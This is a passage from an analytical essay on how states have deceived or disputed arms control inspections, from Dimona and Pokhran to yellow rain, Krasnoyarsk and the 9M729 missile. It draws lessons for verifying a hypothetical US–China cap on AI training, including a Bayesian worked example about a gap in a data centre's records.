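The records also showed that the reactor had run at under 8 percent of its capacity the previous year. A reactor of this type makes very roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so the recorded 739 megawatt-days would have produced about 0.7 kg. If it had run at its full 26 megawatts all year, it would have made more than 9 kg, enough for at least one bomb. The team saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made 3 kg, and thought deliberate deception was possible but unlikely.

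In 1967 the visitors asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material, which might have revealed plutonium work even if the equipment was hidden. Their hosts checked with someone else and refused, saying the original arrangement ruled out samples, instruments and photographs. The team also asked whether the French company Saint-Gobain was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel, and the hosts said no. Saint-Gobain had already supplied the underground reprocessing plant at Dimona, but the *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) stated as fact that the site had no such plant.

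A state that deceives its inspectors can also deceive every government that relies on them. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to use the American inspection visits to reassure Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, that Israel was not making a bomb. Eshkol objected because he wanted Nasser to stay uncertain, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020).

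### What American intelligence suspected

On 2 December 1960, before the first visit, an American interagency intelligence committee correctly reported that the project included a plant for separating plutonium. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American report of its time that included this finding without qualification. Later analysts did not repeat the finding, and nobody has explained why. These analysts assumed that Israel would first have to decide to make weapons and would then need about two years to build the plant. The visitors therefore looked for signs of a decision Israel had made years earlier.

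People continued to raise doubts about Dimona. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli leaders in January 1965 and told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that Israel was already building nuclear weapons. The embassy's science attaché, Robert Webber, thought the visiting teams were badly underestimating Dimona. In February 1967 several Israelis told the embassy that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona and could assemble a bomb in six to eight weeks.

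Thomas Hughes, the head of intelligence at the State Department, could neither prove nor disprove this. Some of the information seemed to come from a committee of Israeli professors that had campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1961. Hughes wrote in *Nuclear Developments* that its members were "biased on the subject", but he recommended cultivating them because they might have friends or relatives at Dimona. He thought only another visit could settle the matter. The ambassador, Walworth Barbour, welcomed Washington's caution about the "alarming reports", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*. Six weeks later the April team visited and found nothing. In late May or early June, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

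Better access would probably have helped. Cohen and Burr argue that the rules Kennedy wanted, with full access and samples, resembled the IAEA's later system and might have given the Americans a realistic chance of detecting the deception. Israel might also have refused such visits. A refusal would have given Washington some evidence of concealment, but Washington would then have had to decide how to respond.

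### Why Washington stopped looking

By late 1968 many American officials believed that Israel had the bomb or soon would. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, a formula the deputy defence minister, Shimon Peres, had improvised when Kennedy questioned him in 1963. Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel, took "introduce" to mean possess. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that a country introduced a weapon only by testing or announcing it, a definition that let Israel build any number of bombs without breaking its promise.

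In 1969 Pentagon leaders wanted to make delivery of the Phantom jets depend on Israel's answers. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*). Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the region, was just as worried about the bomb but expected open pressure to cause extraordinary political controversy at home (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", because it might lead Moscow to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee and so tighten its hold on them. Nixon declined to use the jets to pressure Israel.

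The last American team visited Dimona in July 1969 and complained that it could not examine the site fully. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), its members felt that their government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". Nixon met the new Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September. Historians have found no record of the conversation, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a bomb and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. The White House then ended the visits without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule another in June 1970. The visits had become a liability because a thorough one might have produced proof that Washington would have had to act on. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was sure Israel had the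 bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced that it did.

Shared democracy only partly explains why Washington was lenient with Israel. Israel's support among American voters certainly made a confrontation politically harder, but in the late 1980s American presidents also certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, despite growing evidence of its programme. Pakistan was under military rule when the practice began, and Washington needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. A patron overlooks evidence when acting on it seems likely to do its own interests more harm than good, and shared democracy is only one of the things that can add to that harm. Under a US–China cap on AI training, Beijing would have reason to ask what Washington would do if an American ally broke the cap, and Washington could ask the same about China's partners.

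### India's peaceful explosion

Nobody inspected CIRUS, the reactor that mattered most in India. Canada agreed in 1956 to provide the 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water it needed to run. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave Washington a similar assurance about the heavy water. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The IAEA did not open until 1957, and the suppliers did not add inspections to CIRUS later, although they required them for power reactors they sold India in the 1960s. India supplied uranium fuel of its own and by the mid-1960s had openly built a reprocessing plant a few minutes from the reactor.

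On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a plutonium device in a shaft under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That sounded less absurd then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had experimented with nuclear blasts for digging and releasing natural gas. The NPT, which India had refused to join, also promised its members a share in the benefits of such explosions.

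India's suppliers had nevertheless told it how they interpreted the promise. In 1970 the United States informed India that it would not regard any nuclear explosion using CIRUS plutonium as peaceful. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, gave Indira Gandhi a similar warning in a 1971 letter. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement in light of a "hypothetical contingency", without accepting the Canadian interpretation or saying that she would act against it.

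Israel agreed to visits and then deceived the visitors. India, which had no inspectors to deceive, took advantage of a vague promise. Its suppliers had tried to clarify that promise and kept helping even though it remained vague. The Indian government was fairly open about the general idea, and Gandhi told parliament in 1972 that scientists were studying peaceful underground explosions. But it hid the date of the test and played down the military purpose. Raja Ramanna, who led the scientific work, admitted in 1997 that "the test was not all that peaceful". Yet the device was too bulky to be a practical weapon, and India took more than a decade to build ones it could deliver, so Gandhi may not have decided in 1974 whether she wanted an arsenal.

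Better inspection could have exposed Israel's deception, but it would not have settled the argument with India. An inspector who traced the plutonium from the CIRUS reactor to the Pokhran test would still have had to argue about whether the test was "peaceful". An AI agreement that banned training for military purposes would invite the same kind of dispute.

India did deceive foreign observers before its next tests, in May 1998. American satellites had spotted preparations at Pokhran in 1995, so this time the engineers worked mostly at night and returned their equipment to its usual place before morning, and the tests surprised the US government.

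Canada stopped its nuclear assistance within days of the 1974 test. The United States had sided with Pakistan in the 1971 war and was not India's patron, but it still responded mildly. Kissinger, now secretary of state, saw no benefit in scolding a country for something it had already done, and the United States sent India another shipment of reactor fuel the next month. It put more effort into persuading other suppliers to tighten their rules.

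### What the democratic institutions knew

| Institution | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Ben-Gurion bypassed almost all his ministers; Eshkol discussed the underground plant with senior ones in 1963 | The foreign minister had two days' notice of the test; the defence minister learned of it afterwards |
| Parliament | Heard in 1960 that Dimona was for research | Heard in 1972 about studies of peaceful explosions, and in 1974 about the test once it was over |
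| Press | Could not report the weapons work, because of military censorship | Reported the test after the government announced it |
| Voters | Never received an official account | Learned of the test on the day |

George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), the source for the details of the Indian cabinet, estimates that no more than about 75 scientists and engineers worked on the device. Only a handful of advisers took part in Gandhi's decision. Israel's project involved more people because Dimona took years to build and employed many workers, but Ben-Gurion also kept it from most generals and the Knesset's oversight committees, and out of the ordinary budget. Avner Cohen's *Israel’s NC3 Profile*, for the Nautilus Institute, calls the programme "a nondemocratic state within a democratic state".

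Elections gave Israel a reason to put off visits that a ruler who faced no voters could not have used. In autumn 1964 Eshkol asked Johnson to postpone the next visit until after the November 1965 election, saying that a leak would damage him politically. American officials called this a pretext, though Eshkol was falling out with Ben-Gurion at the time and may have been telling the truth. Washington insisted on the January visit but waived the one due six months later. In August 1969 Rabin cited another election to explain his government's silence about its nuclear plans.

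A leak to the press led Israel to demand more secrecy, which is not the effect that theories of democratic openness predict. An American reporter learned of the 1965 visit after it took place. Nasser later spoke of destroying Israel's nuclear potential, and the Israeli hosts told the 1966 team that the leak had prompted him. Israel also refused IAEA inspection because it believed that site plans filed in Vienna would reach Egypt and help it bomb Dimona. This fear may have been sincere as well as convenient, and any government with hostile neighbours might have faced the same transparency–security trade-off.

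In Israel, the censor had more influence than reporters over what the public learned about the nuclear programme. Newspapers could quote foreign publications on nuclear matters, as Yoel Cohen explains, so Israelis learned about their own programme largely from abroad. The fullest account came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, talked to a British newspaper. Avner Cohen has described a ten-year conflict with Israel's security authorities over his history of events that were by then decades old. Oversight remains thin, with a Knesset subcommittee of secret membership overseeing the programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel nuclear program has less oversight than other democracies*. Middlebury, the American college where Avner Cohen teaches, reports that Israel's high court rejected a petition for a law to regulate the programme.

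American institutions did not expose the secret either. The Atomic Energy Commission sent its 1966 report to the congressional committee on atomic energy, with instructions to keep even the visit secret. Few legislators saw the report, which described Dimona as a research centre. Three years later, Nixon could overrule most of his senior officials without a public argument because the public did not know about the issue.

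Secrecy explains why nobody stopped these governments beforehand, but not why voters didn't punish them afterwards. A month after the Pokhran test, a survey by the Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that about nine in ten of the literate adults who had heard of it were proud of it, while a railway strike and rising prices were hurting Gandhi. In Israel, polls from the 1980s and 1990s found large majorities in favour of nuclear weapons and of keeping quiet about them. The case for democratic reliability assumes that voters dislike leaders who break promises, but many voters in both countries seem to have cared much more about what the deception achieved than about the foreigners it misled. If a secret training run gave a democracy a clear lead in AI, its government might likewise expect more praise than blame.

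### How far two cases reach

Israel and India show that democracies sometimes deceive other countries about their most important weapons. Israel's case also shows that such deception is not limited to rivals, since Israel misled a fellow democracy that was its most important friend. Israel's deception continued under three prime ministers and through two elections, so it cannot be attributed to a single leader.

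The two cases cannot show how often democracies deceive. They were chosen because they involved deception, so they provide no information about democracies that had a similar motive and kept their word. If only five democracies, including these two, had ever been this tempted, the rate of deception would be 40 percent. If forty had been, it would be 5 percent. It is hard to count the democracies that were tempted, because a government that considers cheating and decides against it leaves few traces. One known case is Sweden, which did extensive research on a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave up the idea and joined the NPT.

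The evidence is also uneven because it depends on which archives are open. Historians can reconstruct the Dimona visits because the American government kept detailed records and has released many of them, while most of Israel's nuclear files remain closed. If a state, democratic or not, deceives inspectors from a country with closed archives, the deception may never appear in any count of such cases.

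## Disputed evidence and who interprets it

The American teams at Dimona gave a friendly government the benefit of the doubt and missed a bomb programme, but governments that distrust each other can see violations that never happened. Many arms control disputes have been about evidence with more than one possible explanation, such as yellow spots on a leaf or a radar facing the wrong way.

### Yellow rain

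In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia, as Tucker recounts in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (2001). Using them would have broken the 1925 ban on chemical warfare. The Soviet government denied the allegations. Hmong refugees from Laos and soldiers from Cambodia had described hundreds of attacks, most often involving a yellow substance that fell like rain from aircraft. They handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported poisons called trichothecenes in some of the samples, and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

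Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led the criticism of these claims. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) draws on declassified telegrams to set out the case against them. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, saw pollen in a sample under a microscope. Scientists in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples this way, and all were mostly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had added pollen on purpose, because grains of that size would stay in the lungs. One intelligence analyst called it a "clever, clever mixture".

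In 1983 a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution found that the pollen in the spots came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984, Meselson and two bee specialists watched wild honeybees in Thailand leave their nests, fly almost too high to see and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over about an acre. Refugees who had reported chemical attacks identified bee droppings as the poison.

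The laboratory results also proved unreliable. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 samples from alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none in theirs. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same poisons, so it might have contaminated its samples. In 1987 an analyst at the Army's medical intelligence centre counted positive results for 24 of 146 people (16 percent) whom investigators had tested only for comparison. In an earlier batch, nearly 40 percent of the samples from alleged victims were positive, but with so many positives in the comparison group, a positive result was weak evidence of an attack.

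A joint team from the State and Defense Departments spent three years in Thailand checking the refugees' accounts. One man who had said he saw attacks "with his own eyes" told the team he had only heard about them. In November 1985 the team reported that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion, but the government did not publish this finding. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the president's 1987 report to Congress on Soviet violations repeated the charge. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) notes that Washington has never withdrawn it.

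The suspicion behind the charge was reasonable, because the Soviet Union did have a huge secret biological weapons programme. No evidence has emerged, however, that the programme included trichothecenes. Because officials were right about Soviet intentions in general, they found it easier to believe a particular accusation that was wrong. Critics could also be too trusting of Soviet accounts. For years Meselson thought it plausible that contaminated meat had caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, as the Soviets claimed. In 1992 a team he led there traced the outbreak to a military laboratory.

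### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and some officials thought it was preparation for a nationwide defence.

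Experts on both sides privately understood the radar better than their governments' public statements suggested. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, published a December 1986 memo in which Vitalii Kataev, the Soviet arms adviser, acknowledged that the radar broke the treaty. A CIA paper from June 1986 had correctly concluded that the radar would close a gap in Soviet early warning, and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Washington was therefore right that the radar broke the treaty, although its more alarmed officials misjudged what the radar was for.

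The Soviet government took three more years to admit the violation. Members of Congress visited the site in September 1987, and their party took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but the Americans insisted on demolition. Soviet ministers then advised holding out for concessions. Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later promoted a proposal to turn the radar into a centre for other uses, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets refused to give.

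Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' paper two years earlier. The admission came seven months after the first competitive national elections, so political opening may have made it easier, but better relations with Washington had also made it less damaging.

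### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

In 1974 the two countries agreed not to test any nuclear weapon more powerful than 150 kilotons, meaning the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Seismologists estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the magnitude of the shock wave it sent through the ground. They had learned to do this in Nevada, where the government knew the yields of its own tests. But the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens shock waves more than the cold, old rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. With *m* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, typical formulas are:

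Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 would be about 490 kilotons by the Nevada formula and 160 by the Kazakh one. American agencies corrected for the difference but disagreed about how much to correct. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Many seismologists outside government thought its correction was too small, and in 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates by about 20 percent.

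Even with the right formula, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. If a country tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit every time, about half its tests would appear to exceed it, and one in 40 would appear to exceed 300 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

Better measurements eventually settled the matter. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the Soviet test site. Hoffman reports that the Soviet military insisted on switching them off if testing resumed. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory with cables buried near the explosion. This method gave a yield that did not depend on the geology. The treaty came into force in 1990 and gave each side the right to measure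 the other's large tests this way. The correction for Kazakh rock would have been the same under any Soviet government, though a more open one might have released the geological data sooner.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a land-based missile with a range above the INF Treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly no more than 480 kilometres.

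In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained the charge. He said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile land launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they showed that the missile could fly a banned distance from a mobile land launcher. The United States did not publish the tracking data behind this account, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust American intelligence 15 years after its failure over Iraq.

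NATO endorsed the finding in December 2018. The next month Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow, but the display could not establish the missile's range, and American officials did not attend. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, and according to Ukrainian accounts one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, Russia's figure for the missile's range was false and the American accusation was right.

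### Accusations against the United States

The Soviet Union was similarly suspicious of unclear American behaviour. In the 1970s the US Air Force put shelters over missile silos that crews were working on. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its satellites' view, which the 1972 agreement on missile launchers forbade. The United States answered that the shelters kept out the weather. The complaint went to a private commission that the two governments had created for such questions, and in 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by about half. The next treaty, signed in 1979, banned shelters that interfered with verification.

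The ministers' paper on the Krasnoyarsk radar, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, criticised the United States for putting a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside its own territory. The US government replied that it was modernising a radar site older than the treaty. Some American arms control specialists found this unconvincing because the new radar used a different technology.

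During the 9M729 dispute, Russia objected to the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania because they resembled the ones American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. A land-based Tomahawk would have broken the INF Treaty. The United States said that the Romanian base lacked the necessary software and equipment. Russia could not check this from outside, and Congress and a free press did not reassure it. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a similar launcher on land. The test did not show that the Romanian launchers could do the same, but it made Russia's concern seem more plausible.

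Both governments assumed that an unexplained ability was a threat because the other was a rival, so these complaints can be explained without a theory about how democracies behave. Similarly, officials in Washington reached different conclusions about yellow rain and Soviet test yields even though they all knew that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship.

### Iran in June 2025

At the end of May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. The agency also concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at several sites in an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that such a programme was continuing, but said it could not confirm that all Iran's nuclear work was peaceful.

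On 12 June the agency's board ruled that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. The finding concerned unanswered questions, mostly about old work, and did not mean that Iran was building a bomb. Israel attacked the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps towards turning its uranium into weapons. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Asked about this on 17 June, Donald Trump said he didn't care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having one. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

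Trump and Gabbard served in the same government and had access to the same intelligence. On the IAEA board, 19 states voted for the finding, 3 voted against it and 11 abstained. Russia and China voted against it. But three democracies, Brazil, India and South Africa, abstained, and Morocco, a monarchy, voted in favour. A state's relations with Washington and Tehran predict its vote better than its form of government does. Iran's own regime type probably mattered more, since its opponents feared what its rulers would do with a bomb, but its hostility to Israel and its record of concealment would have alarmed them whatever its form of government.

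### How much doubt is acceptable

Verification is adequate when a government decides it can accept the remaining doubt about compliance. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of nuclear test negotiations, treats the acceptable level of doubt as a political settlement. As Daley summarises the argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion has costs, but it cannot determine how much risk a government should accept. People who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable.

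Anyone who opposes the treaty for other reasons can therefore use whatever doubt remains. In 1959 American scientists worked out that a country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. A later American experiment confirmed the effect, reducing the signal by a factor of about 70, which would make a 5-kiloton test look like one of about 70 tonnes. But the country would have to dig a cavity roughly 85 metres across, deep underground, without anyone noticing, and keep in all the radioactive gas. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that a country could do all this and called the ban unverifiable. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of exposure. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, including "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

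Democratic procedures can raise the standard of proof. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it, and its supporters have to satisfy some of those who trust the rival least. The US took 16 years to ratify the 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests, partly because of doubts about Soviet yields. An autocrat may have fewer skeptics to satisfy, although generals and security chiefs can play the same role. Regime type may therefore affect how much proof a government demands as well as how much it offers.

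Panda and McKeon argue that the more harm a technology could do, the harder governments find it to set aside the worst case. That would raise the standard of proof for an AI agreement even further.

### What survey experiments can isolate

In the arms control disputes, the country under suspicion was usually both an autocracy and a rival of its accuser. Survey experiments can separate the effects of autocracy and rivalry, because researchers can invent a country and choose its form of government at random. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked 762 Britons and 1,273 Americans whether they would support an attack on the nuclear sites of a country that would soon have its first nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and the descriptions also varied its alliances and trade.

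In Britain, 34 percent of respondents supported attacking the autocracy and 21 percent supported attacking the democracy. In the United States, the figures were 53 and 42 percent. Respondents also saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. These differences come from the form of government alone, since the countries were otherwise the same on average.

In early 2023 researchers repeated the experiment in seven democracies, with about 3,000 people in each. The average effect was in the same direction but about half as large. It was clear in five countries, weaker in Nigeria and absent in India, where respondents may have been thinking of Pakistan's periods of elected government. A separate experiment in China also varied whether the UN had approved the use of force. Respondents there did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other states. Chinese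 officials may therefore give the United States little credit for being a democracy.

The word "democracy" can also suggest other things about a country. Three political scientists argued in 2025 that American respondents imagine a democracy as mostly white and are reluctant to attack it for that reason. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed those researchers' data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support for an attack by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the description did not mention race and by 0.25 when it did, a difference that could easily be chance. Race therefore seems to explain little of the effect, though respondents may make other assumptions about democracies, such as that they are friendlier.

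The one direct comparison of officials and the public found that officials respond more strongly to the word "democracy". Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, gave the same task to 985 members of the American public and 147 State Department employees. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary countries and chose which country in each pair it would be more justifiable to attack. Both groups were more reluctant to attack democracies, and the employees much more so. Education may explain part of the difference, since college graduates in the public sample were also more reluctant to attack democracies than other respondents were.

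Even so, these surveys are a poor guide to how officials would judge a disputed reading. Respondents knew that the country was building a bomb and only had to say what they would do about it. An analyst in a treaty dispute has to estimate whether a violation happened. The analyst also knows how China is governed, has years of other information about it and works for an agency with its own interests. The State Department volunteers, recruited through LinkedIn advertisements, may also differ from the intelligence officers who would see the evidence first. Public opinion on these subjects can also shift easily. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes differences between elite and public views partly to how little most people know or think about these weapons.

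Surveys about AI have not yet tested whether people would judge the same evidence of cheating differently if the rival were a democracy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries including China and the United States, found that people preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans favoured multinational oversight even though they viewed possible Chinese dominance in AI very unfavourably. In an older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an AI arms race with China barely changed Americans' views. Parallel surveys in the United States and China found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the other country's least, but rivalry could produce that pattern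 even if regime type had no effect.

### One gap in the records, two conclusions

Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings among the AI verification problems that may prove manageable. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to the cap on training, and a Chinese data centre with 400,000 chips has been sending hashes to the American side. When American inspectors ask for the data behind 75 days of hashes, the operator says it was lost when a storage system failed. At the speeds assumed earlier, 75 days is just long enough for a forbidden training run.

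Bayes' rule shows how far this should change an analyst's mind:

odds of a violation afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the gap if China cheated ÷ chance of the gap if it did not)

Suppose such a gap would appear in 50 percent of cases of cheating, because a cheat would often destroy the data, and at 5 percent of honest sites. The gap then multiplies the odds of cheating by 10. Two analysts can both reason correctly from this evidence and still reach different conclusions. One who thought beforehand that the chance of cheating was 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, should now put it at 17 percent, while one who started at 30 percent should now put it at 81 percent.

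More evidence can bring them closer together. Suppose inspectors visit and find damage that fits the operator's story, which would happen at 90 percent of honest sites but only 20 percent of cheating ones. Suppose also that backups from a few randomly chosen days survive and contain only chatbot work, which is ten times as likely if the site is honest.

| Evidence so far | Analyst who started at 2 percent | Analyst who started at 30 percent |
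|---|---|---|
| The gap | 17 percent | 81 percent |
| The gap and the damaged storage | 4 percent | 49 percent |
| The gap, the damage and the backups | 0.5 percent | 9 percent |

Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If ignoring a real violation would do four times as much harm as punishing an honest China, Washington should act once the chance of a violation passes 20 percent. With that threshold, the two analysts would give opposite advice after seeing only the gap, but both would advise leaving China alone after seeing all three pieces of evidence. If ignoring a violation would do 19 times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 5 percent and they would disagree again.

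Regime type can enter this calculation in two places. An analyst who believes that autocracies cheat twice as often as democracies would start with an estimate of 4 percent instead of 2 percent. The gap would then raise the estimate to 29 percent, past the 20 percent threshold. But the same analyst should also ask how often honest officials in an autocracy lose records or hide a failure from their superiors, as Saddam's officials did. If 15 percent of honest Chinese sites would show such a gap, the estimate falls to 12 percent, and Washington should wait for more evidence. An analyst who considers only how often autocracies cheat will therefore be too ready to accuse them.

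The extra checks also have to be done in time. In Gan's worked example, a pause in AI development stops being worthwhile in the nineteenth month, when a country would have less than about seven months to respond to a secret advance. American investigators had samples of yellow rain for about three years before anyone examined them under a microscope and recognised the pollen.

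## Secrecy as the policy of the weaker side

Chinese officials and scholars have long said that their country is secretive because openness harms a weak country more than a strong one. In a commentary for Beijing Review (2012), a state-run magazine, one expert argued that a strong country deters its enemies by showing its forces, while a weaker country that does so only makes itself more vulnerable. Governments often infer a different reason when a rival refuses inspectors, namely that it is hiding a violation. If weakness is the real reason for China's secrecy, one-party rule has little to do with it. A weak democracy would be just as secretive, and China should open up as it grows stronger.

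### Why China hides its numbers

Wu Riqiang, a political scientist who used to design missiles, makes the nuclear version of this argument in a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016). The United States and Russia could tell each other where their missile bases were because each had too many weapons for the other to destroy. Britain and France had small arsenals but always kept at least one quiet submarine on patrol, so they could safely publish the size of those arsenals. China had few warheads and no quiet submarines, and it usually kept its land-based missiles off alert. It could not be sure of hitting back after an attack, so it tried to keep attackers unsure whether they had found all its weapons. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, calls this "quantitative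 ambiguity".

Around 2000 China had roughly 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. Suppose an attacker had found 20 and had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. It would have a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker also thought there was an even chance that China had hidden others elsewhere, the chance of complete success would fall to 18 percent. With 300 missiles, the chance of destroying every one would be about one in five million even if the attacker knew where they all were, so hiding the number would add almost nothing. But on average 15 would survive, and a missile defence might stop those. According to the Brookings essay, American missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than anything else. No particular number of warheads therefore guarantees that China will feel safe enough to be open.

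Wu thought that publishing exact numbers, locations and missile accuracy would endanger China's deterrent but that publishing a rough total would not. He urged the government to announce an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads, which it has not done.

### Where China admits inspectors

China accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. The Chinese State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports that the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories. That is about 25 visits a year, more than any other member has received. In 2002 China also became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force.

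This record shows that a one-party state can accept foreign inspectors. It is weaker evidence about military secrecy, because inspecting a pesticide factory doesn't reveal where missiles are. The chemical inspectors also work for an international body and apply the same treaty to every member. The IAEA's access is narrower still. A recognised nuclear power chooses which plants to offer for inspection, and China's protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

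An earlier episode is harder to reconcile with the argument from weakness. In the 1980s and 1990s, China showed American visitors almost all its facilities for developing nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. Wu writes that Beijing knew some of the visitors were intelligence officers. According to the Brookings essay, Washington had indicated that it would host Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site but later refused. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

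China was much weaker relative to the United States during those visits than it is now, so weakness alone cannot explain why it later became more guarded. Its relations with Washington fit the timing better. In the 1980s the two countries were almost allies against the Soviet Union, and Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's leaders have always shaped their nuclear force around the country they saw as their main adversary. The visits may also have served China's interests by showing the Americans that its bombs worked but not how many it had.

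### A larger arsenal, much the same secrecy

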